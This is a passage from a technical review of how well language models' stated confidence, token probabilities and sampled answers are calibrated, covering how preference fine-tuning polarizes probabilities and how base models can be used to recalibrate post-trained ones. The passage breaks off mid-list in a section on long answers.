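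That demonstration cannot fully explain the current restrictions, because Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI more than a year after it. The forum reply about the Gemini 3 models gives no reason for removing log-probabilities. OpenAI restricts them for reasoning use but not for non-reasoning use, and one error message that users quote reads only that reasoning models do not support them. One technical argument for this distinction is that the probabilities of a visible answer leave out the uncertainty in the hidden reasoning. But those probabilities could still be useful for ranking answers, and nobody outside the company can test this without access to them.

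### Calibration in Humanity's Last Exam

An evaluation that covers models from several companies needs a signal that all of them provide, and often the only one is verbalized confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, uses this signal. Its standard prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second language model compares the answer with the reference answer. The benchmark reports accuracy and a calibration error computed from the stated confidences.

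This calibration error is a root-mean-square version of the ECE:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Six answers with a gap of 0.5 and four with a gap of 0.1 have an ECE of 0.34 and a root-mean-square error of 0.39. The root-mean-square error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins, so figures from Humanity's Last Exam look slightly worse than ECE figures from other studies.

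In early 2025, every model that Phan and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 70%. The models got most of the questions wrong but usually stated high confidence.

These figures are partly a result of how the makers chose the questions. They tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on ten of every 100 questions it answers with 90% confidence, and a test built only from those ten would show 90% confidence and zero accuracy. The early figures therefore show that the models were overconfident on these questions, but they overstate how overconfident the same models were on ordinary questions. The effect should be weaker for later models, which the makers did not use to select the questions.

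Higher accuracy on the benchmark can also lower the calibration error, even if the confidences don't improve. A model that always states 90% has an error of 82 percentage points when it answers 8% of the questions correctly, and 20 points when it answers 70% correctly. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

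## How preference fine-tuning changes token probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training, and compared the probability the model gave each option's label with how often options given that probability were correct. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE was 0.074.

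Both figures are small compared with those of most other studies because OpenAI counted all four options of each question, not just the most likely one. Suppose a model is right on 86% of questions and always puts all its probability on one option. For the options it chooses, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.14. The other three options get a probability of 0 but are each correct about 4.7% of the time, a gap of 0.047. Averaged over all four options, the gap is 0.07. GPT-4's base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, so if accuracy on the tested part was similar, an ECE of 0.074 is about what a model would get by always putting all its probability on one option.

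The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the change was not due to a loss of ability. OpenAI published few details of the training, so readers cannot tell from the charts which step caused the change.

Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model. According to *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024), the chat version's ECE was higher by 0.1 to 0.2 on all three of their question sets. The 2024 paper also tested how well uncertainty ranks answers before and after instruction tuning. Rankings based on token probabilities consistently got worse after tuning, while rankings based on ten samples, compared by a measure suited to the task, stayed about the same or improved. Instruction tuning may therefore disturb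 the probabilities of particular wordings more than the model's spread over different answers.

### What reward training does to a probability

In RLHF, developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model from the previous training stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

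Here π gives the probability of each answer y to a question, π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

The best possible π has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

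where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The training objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, so it is highest when π = π*. DPO aims at the same optimum.

For two answers A and B, taking logarithms turns this into an addition:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The log-odds of A rise by 1/0.5 = 2, from 0.405 to 2.405, which makes the probability of A about 0.92. If the original 0.6 was calibrated, the model is now overconfident. With a β of 0.1, the same reward difference would push the probability of A above 0.9999, so a weak penalty can polarize the probabilities even when the rewards differ only modestly.

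The added term depends on the reward, which in RLHF is an estimate of what people prefer. People may prefer a response for its tone, length or layout, none of which indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

Even a reward that perfectly tracks correctness encourages a model to concentrate probability on one answer. Suppose a model cannot tell ten questions apart, and the right answer is A for six of them and B for four. If it answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time and earns more reward. Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, is instead lowest when the model's probabilities match the 60/40 split. It averages 0.67 when A has a probability of 0.6, and 1.85 when A has 0.99, because the loss is then very high on the four questions where the answer is B.

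These formulas explain the direction of the change better than its size. They describe the optimum, but real training stops before reaching it. They also treat each answer as a single item, although a model produces it token by token.

### Whether one temperature can undo the change

The Anthropic study that introduced P(True) in 2022 included a brief test of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's label probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three sets of questions. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

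As the formula shows, reward training adds a term to the log-odds. A temperature divides them, so a single temperature can undo the change on every question only if the added term is always the same multiple of the original log-odds. This would happen if an answer's reward advantage were proportional to its log-odds under the reference model. The table shows four cases with β = 0.5.

| Reference probability of A | Reward for A minus reward for B | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 | Temperature that restores the original |
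|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.35 | None |

In the second row, a temperature of 2.5 leaves A at 0.72, still well above 0.6. In the third row, the same temperature lowers A too far, to below its original 0.9. In the last row, training has made B more likely than A, and no temperature can change which answer ranks first.

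Adjusting the temperature can give a low ECE without restoring individual probabilities. ECE compares averages over groups of answers, so probabilities left too high and too low can cancel out within a group. The 2022 result shows that the average distortion in one model was close to a uniform sharpening, but not that every probability returned to its earlier value.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

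Pretraining teaches models to predict tokens, so it is not obvious why the probabilities of whole answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why semantic confidence is calibrated, starting from the idea that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss.

If a model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, the model could lower its average loss by making the same change on each of those questions. It would multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. The top answer's total would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of its wordings would stay the same. The loss would rise by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, and fall by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the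 other 40%. The average change in loss would be 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, can reduce its loss. The result holds for any way of grouping answers, including by meaning.

The next step is to assume that a base model has few easy improvements left, because pretraining reduces the loss for a long time. The model can still lack knowledge, as long as it has learned the adjustments that are easy for it to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models.

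It remains to say when the adjustment is easy. A model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has to choose "The" before it reaches "Paris". To lower the total probability of all answers that mean Paris, it must already change the probability of its first token, according to how likely each possible beginning is to lead to Paris. For an adjustment of strength τ, the new token probabilities are

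$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

where x is the question, z_<i are the tokens so far, z_i is the next token, and g_i is the probability that an answer with this beginning ends up with the top answer's meaning. In the example, τ is −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can already compute g_i, it needs only a small additional calculation to make the adjustment. Their proof concerns what a model can represent, which is weaker than showing that training will find it.

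Under this theory, a base model should therefore be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not it can identify the right answer. For example, if a model would answer "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30% of the time, it only has to predict those shares before it starts writing.

The argument also depends on the questions resembling the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

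The same reasoning may explain why language models differ from image classifiers, which are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on unseen text rises, whereas developers of classifiers care more about accuracy than loss and often keep training after the loss on unseen images has started to rise. This can leave easily fixed calibration errors in place.

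### Three predictions and the evidence for them

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Base models should have calibrated semantic confidence when they answer directly.
- Preference fine-tuning and RLVR can break this calibration, because they do not minimize cross-entropy.
- Reasoning step by step before answering can break it too, because the model cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

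More than 650 evaluations covered base and instruction-tuned models that answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Only the base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were reliably well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

Among base models that answered directly, those with higher accuracy were no better calibrated. The 2022 Anthropic study found that larger base models had better calibrated label probabilities, so size seems to improve calibration for multiple-choice questions but not for sampled free-text answers.

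Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. This comparison cannot show that preference fine-tuning was the cause, since instruction-tuned models have usually had supervised fine-tuning too. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions derived from it, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The theory predicts this pattern, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy.

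Label probabilities show a similar result in another series of models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had released after successive stages of post-training. They used medical multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA dataset.

| Post-training of Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | Brier score |
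|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 |

DPO added about 0.10 to the ECE, while RLVR added almost nothing. The SFT model was not well calibrated either. Llama-3-8B, a closely related base model, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same dataset, so supervised fine-tuning may also have worsened calibration. A model with a low training loss on example responses can still be poorly calibrated on medical questions, which may look quite different from those examples.

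The prediction about reasoning also held for mathematics. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that did the same were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, a harder set of mostly competition-level problems. Post-training is therefore not the only cause of miscalibration, and a comparison of base and post-trained models is hard to interpret if only the post-trained model reasons before answering.

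Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to predict the model's final answer to a GSM8K problem from the question alone. In the step-by-step condition, this meant predicting the answer without generating the reasoning. They then measured how closely the predictions matched the model's actual distribution of answers. The original model tended to be better calibrated when the match was closer. The test doesn't require correct answers because it compares the predictions only with the model's own answers. However, it covers one model family and one dataset, and problems whose answers are hard to predict may differ in other ways that affect calibration.

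### Polarization in later models

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison with about 20 open models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Each model answered more than 25,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, ARC (school science) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They limited each model's answers to A, B, C or D, and used the label probability of its top choice as the confidence.

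Instruction tuning usually increased the ECE, as it had for GPT-4, but the amount varied by model. Polarization was more consistent. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, though a few Mistral models did not.

Polarization is related to overconfidence but distinct from it, since a model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy on average. A polarized model's ECE is close to its error rate, so on easy questions it may be lower than that of a base model whose confidence varies sensibly with difficulty. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the distribution of confidences as well as the ECE. The link between ECE and error rate also helps explain why they found higher ECEs on harder tasks such as GPQA, where a polarized model makes more errors.

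The choice of prompt made the comparison somewhat uneven. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one under which models put the most probability on the four letters, averaged over all types of model. With this prompt, instruction-tuned models put a total probability of 0.99 on the letters, but base models put only 0.24. Another prompt gave 0.59 for base models and 0.36 for instruction-tuned ones. The base models' normalized label probabilities therefore describe a choice among letters that they would often not have written. Base models were still less polarized, although this problem would, if anything, be expected to make them look worse.

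Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were strongly polarized after reasoning, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models were less polarized and better calibrated. This variation was more closely associated with the developer than with model size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain it.

Only six reasoning models support this conclusion, and some were unusual. Magistral almost never finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to respond with a letter. This interruption may have affected its label probabilities. The two DeepSeek models were distilled versions of R1, that is, Llama and Qwen models trained on the larger model's outputs. For any reasoning model, a probability near 1 may show only that the model has already chosen an answer in its reasoning.

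### The Qwen3 comparison

Tao and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In their full results, the post-trained models had worse calibration for token confidence at every size, but better calibration and ranking for stated numbers. They nevertheless concluded that post-training improved calibration and ranking for token confidence and for both kinds of verbalized confidence they measured, a conclusion that seems to contradict the findings above.

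| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.275 | 0.248 | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.556 | 0.587 | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 0.593 | 0.632 | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
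| 30B-A3B | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

The 4B model is the clearest case because its accuracy barely changed. Post-training made its token confidence less calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.324 to 0.418, but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.573 to 0.654. These calibration results agree with the GPT-4 charts.

They still differ from the GPT-4 charts in that the Qwen3 base models were badly calibrated too. Much of this is probably because Tao and colleagues measured token confidence as the geometric mean over the entire response, which contained a short explanation, the answer's letter and a stated confidence. Most of those tokens concern wording and layout, and their probabilities can be high even when the letter is wrong. OpenAI measured only the probabilities of the letters. Tao and colleagues' prompt also asked for step-by-step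 analysis, which can disturb calibration even in base models.

The requested format may also have affected the results. Tao and colleagues discarded responses from which they could not extract an answer or a confidence, about 17% on average across all models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, they discarded up to 5,000 of about 12,000 responses. Base models have had less training in following such formats, so a base model and its fine-tuned version may not have been scored on the same questions.

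The improvement in AUROC is harder to interpret. Post-training could have raised the probabilities of sound explanations more than those of faulty ones. It could also have made the layout more predictable, so that the remaining variation in token probabilities was more closely related to the answer. In the 2024 comparison of rankings before and after instruction tuning, however, the ranking based on token probabilities got worse, so the effect evidently depends on the model, the task or how the score is computed. The evidence that post-training harms calibration is more consistent.

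Tao and colleagues also ran the post-trained Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. For the 4B model, this reduced the ECE of token confidence from 0.418 to 0.142 and raised the AUROC from 0.654 to 0.808. Much of the drop in ECE came from accuracy rising from 0.529 to 0.766, which alone closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The higher AUROC shows that the scores also became more informative. This fits Müller and colleagues' observation that Qwen3's reasoning models kept more useful label probabilities than most instruction-tuned models.

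### Using the base model to recalibrate

If the base model is calibrated, its probabilities can be used to recalibrate the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues do this without labelled answers. They give both models the same multiple-choice questions and choose the temperature for the post-trained model that minimizes the KL divergence between its label probabilities and the base model's.

Fitting a temperature to match the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. The base model's confidence is in its own answer, and the post-trained model sometimes chooses a different one. Suppose there are two options, and the base model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while the post-trained model chooses B. Raising the temperature lowers the post-trained model's confidence in B towards 0.5 but never below it, so the fit to 0.3 keeps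 improving as the temperature rises without limit. A few such questions can raise the fitted temperature for all the others. The post-trained model may also be right when the two disagree, since it is often more accurate.

Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option, then apply it to all questions. The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU. The last column gives the result of ordinary temperature scaling with labelled answers.

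| Post-trained model | Original ECE | Fitted to the base model | Fitted to labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, and slightly better for three of the four models. The labelled baseline is fairly easy to match, because MMLU provides only a small set of labelled validation questions for each subject. Luo and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the results do not show that one temperature is enough for all of MMLU.

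The base model does not have to be the one the post-trained model was made from. This matters for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose base versions are not public. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.212 on MedMCQA, which Luo and colleagues reduced with three much smaller base models.

| Base model used as reference | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after fitting | GPT-4o's Brier score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
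| Llama-3-8B | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.150 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.148 |

GPT-4o's original Brier score was 0.216, so its confidences improved by that measure too. The best-calibrated reference gave the best result, though the differences were small. A weaker model can calibrate a stronger one because, when both give the same answer, the weaker model's confidence estimates how often that shared answer is right. The method assumes that a temperature fitted to the questions where the models agree also suits the rest, which are likely to be harder.

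The same approach can recalibrate P(True). Luo and colleagues had models judge free-text answers to TruthfulQA questions. With Qwen2.5-32B as the reference, the ECE of its instruction-tuned version fell from 0.310 to 0.052.

It also helped the models trained with DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO, the ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.251 to 0.054, and the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.212. Müller and colleagues argue that no temperature can repair a polarized model, because the differences between its logits are so large that they no longer carry useful information. They did not test this claim, and the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that it is too pessimistic as a general rule. Still, if training has given right and wrong answers the same near-certain probabilities, no temperature can separate them.

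## Direct comparisons of verbalized confidence and token probabilities

If preference fine-tuning distorts token probabilities, a number the model writes may be a better measure of its confidence. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on five models trained with RLHF: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

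Many of these models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers used semantic confidence, which is the share of ten samples that agreed with the most common answer. The study therefore does not directly compare stated confidence with the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The table shows the ECE of semantic confidence and of the confidence that models stated when asked for four guesses.

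| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

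Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE in 14 of the 15 cases, and the exception was nearly a tie. With only one guess, it did better in 12 cases. For GPT-4, one guess was enough on TriviaQA, where the ECE fell to 0.024. On SciQ, one guess lowered the ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, so much of the gain there came from asking for several guesses.

Some of the sampled share's high ECE comes from the sampling setup. With only ten samples, chance adds to the ECE. The Claude models also used their default top-p of 0.7, which discards less likely tokens. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of at least 0.7 therefore appears in every sample and gets a share of 1. Sampling also cannot detect a misconception that a model repeats every time, which helps explain the ECEs above 0.4 on TruthfulQA.

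These problems probably do not explain the whole difference. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.165 for the sampled share and 0.084 for a single stated number. For GPT-3.5, Tian and colleagues also estimated P(True) from samples. P(True) had a higher ECE than the sampled share on all three datasets, for example 0.312 on SciQ.

Ranking improved less reliably than calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking as the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. Asking for four guesses raised this area in eight of the 15 cases. For Claude 1, the area fell on every dataset, from 0.915 to 0.814 on TriviaQA and from 0.786 to 0.667 on SciQ. The area also depends on accuracy, and the two methods can select different answers, so the confidences alone do not explain these differences.

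The metrics can disagree, as they did for Llama-2 on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence had less than half the ECE of the sampled share but did worse on the other two metrics, with a lower area under the curve (0.816 versus 0.865) and a higher Brier score after temperature scaling (0.182 versus 0.156). On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did better on all three.

### Common and uncommon facts

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, used actual token probabilities and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5 to answer questions in a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". For token confidence, they averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the answer as certain if the average was above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off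 that worked best on a fifth of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

The main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, token confidence had higher alignment than verbalized confidence for all four models. The difference ranged from 0.09 for Mistral (0.72 against 0.63) to 0.27 for Llama-2 (0.73 against 0.45).

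To test less common questions, Ni and colleagues asked the two GPT-3.5 models to name celebrities' parents, then gave them the parents' names and asked for a child. The first kind of fact appears more often in training data. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracies, shows the alignment that results from giving every answer the same verdict, using whichever of the two verdicts gives better alignment.

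| Model | Question | Accuracy | Alignment, written verdict | Alignment, token confidence | Alignment, same verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent | 0.548 | 0.642 | 0.685 | 0.548 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Child | 0.154 | 0.724 | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Parent | 0.578 | 0.620 | 0.767 | 0.578 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Child | 0.132 | 0.680 | 0.882 | 0.868 |

Token confidence beat the written verdicts by more on the less common questions, and Ni and colleagues conclude that token probabilities clearly reflect the gaps in a model's knowledge. However, the models got most of these questions wrong, so calling every answer uncertain would have done almost as well. With a fitted cut-off, which the written verdicts lacked, token confidence marked 86% of one model's answers and 93% of the other's as uncertain.

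When measured by rank correlation with correctness, which needs no cut-off, token confidence had little or no lead on the child questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its correlation fell from 0.58 on the parent questions to 0.42 on the child questions, while that of the written verdict rose from 0.18 to 0.37. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, the written verdict was slightly ahead on the child questions, at 0.44 against 0.41. The larger lead that token confidence had on uncommon facts when a cut-off was used therefore seems to come mostly from fitting the cut-off to questions that the models rarely answered correctly.

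### Letters and labels

Token probabilities are better suited to multiple-choice questions, because a single token carries the whole answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without an explanation. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the label probability of the chosen letter.

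For every model, the label probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, while that of the stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, whether they were right or wrong.

The difference matters when someone uses a cut-off to decide which answers to trust. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cut-off on stated confidence that best separated right answers from wrong ones accepted 90% of the right answers but also 72% of the wrong ones. The best cut-off on label probability accepted 66% of the right answers and only 9.6% of the wrong ones.

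These label probabilities were still far too high to take literally. The best cut-off was 99% for Llama-3.1-70B and rounded to 100% for four other models. Bentegeac and colleagues found a general tendency towards overconfidence, so their case for token probabilities depends on how well they rank answers.

The label probability remained the better measure with other prompts and with exam questions from India, China, Taiwan and France. It was least useful for small models on questions from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

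The label probability may lose this advantage if the model reasons first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which Bentegeac and colleagues had also tested. In most tasks, the models reasoned step by step, then chose an answer and stated a probability for each option. The stated probabilities had an ECE close to that of the label probabilities, and often slightly lower. The label probabilities tended to be higher than the stated ones.

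Michael and colleagues warn that the model's reasoning biases this comparison, because the reasoning can determine the answer letter before the model writes its final answer. Their result also concerns ECE, so it does not contradict the medical study's finding about ranking.

Stated confidence scores also did better in Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification test with Qwen3-32B. The table compares the signals' averages over the four datasets.

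| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.482 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.296 | 0.573 |
| Probability of the label | 0.283 | 0.623 |
| Stated number | 0.235 | 0.661 |
| Stated number, with two guesses | 0.202 | 0.689 |

The ECEs are of little use here, since random numbers did better than a single stated number. The AUROCs are more informative, and they are modestly higher for stated numbers. However, when Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as the least confident labels are rejected, the label probability scored 0.723 and the stated number 0.713. The label probability takes many values, which gives a user more cut-offs to choose from.

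Agreement among samples did poorly, probably because the model usually gave the same label each time. Its rank among the five methods also depended on how the researchers computed the area under the curve. It ranked first when they drew straight lines between the few available cut-offs, and last when they counted only cut-offs that a user could choose.

### Stated numbers, hedging and the whole response

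Tao and colleagues ran the largest comparison by number of models, testing 80 on MMLU-Pro in 2025. They took three signals from the same response: token confidence over the whole text (including a short explanation), the confidence number the model stated, and a hedging score. The prompt asked the model to hedge if it was uncertain. To score the hedging, the researchers removed the stated number and had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate from 0 to 1 how certain the response sounded.

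Averaged across the models, the hedging score had the best ECE and AUROC, each roughly 10% better than the next-best signal. Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging consistently outperforms the other two signals, but their results for individual models are less consistent than that.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, hedging | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
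| GPT-4.1 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| Grok-3 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 |

Tao and colleagues had token probabilities for five OpenAI models. For all five, token confidence was closest to the model's accuracy on average (lowest ECE) but was worst at separating right from wrong answers (lowest AUROC). For the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, token confidence had the highest AUROC at five of eight sizes.

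Much of hedging's average advantage came from weak models such as Mistral-7B, whose stated numbers and token probabilities were no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions, and that Llama 4 Maverick gave such responses a low score. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the score predicted errors even when the model had expressed no doubt.

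The judge's own knowledge may also have helped. Llama 4 Maverick saw the question and the explanation, and it answered 79% of MMLU-Pro correctly itself, so it could have given lower ratings to answers that it recognized as wrong. In a check on sentences such as "Laura believes it is highly likely that their boss owns a blue car", its ratings rose with the strength of the expression. This shows that it understands hedges, but not whether its ratings of exam answers depend only on them.

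The averages also cover different sets of models. The Claude and DeepSeek models returned no usable token probabilities, so only the averages for stated numbers and hedging include them. Some of these models were among the better calibrated. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, had an ECE of 0.055 for its stated numbers.

Seven models appear in both this comparison and the medical study, although the versions may differ. The table shows their AUROCs.

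| Model | Medical, letter probability | Medical, stated number | MMLU-Pro, whole response | MMLU-Pro, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
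| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The stated numbers ranked answers about equally well in both studies, with differences of at most 0.07. The token scores differed by 0.18 to 0.28, so token probabilities clearly outperformed stated confidence in one study but did worse or about the same in the other. This is probably because Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter, written without an explanation, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged over every token of the response, most of which concern wording. MMLU-Pro is also harder and has up to ten options per question, but if difficulty were the main cause, the stated numbers would probably have ranked answers less well too.

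Tao and colleagues tested sampling separately, on seven post-trained Qwen3 models. They drew ten more responses to each question and measured how many gave the same letter as the original response. This agreement had a lower ECE than token confidence, stated numbers or hedging at every size. It also had the highest AUROC for models with 8 billion parameters or more, while hedging had a higher AUROC than agreement for the smaller ones. For Qwen3-32B, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.218 and 0.705 for hedging.

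### Long answers

Müller and colleagues also found sampling to be the best method when models reason at length. In an experiment separate from their work on label probabilities, they collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models to questions in science and mathematics. They drew ten responses per prompt and compared four signals:

- a number that the model stated after its answer
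- P(True), also measured after the answer
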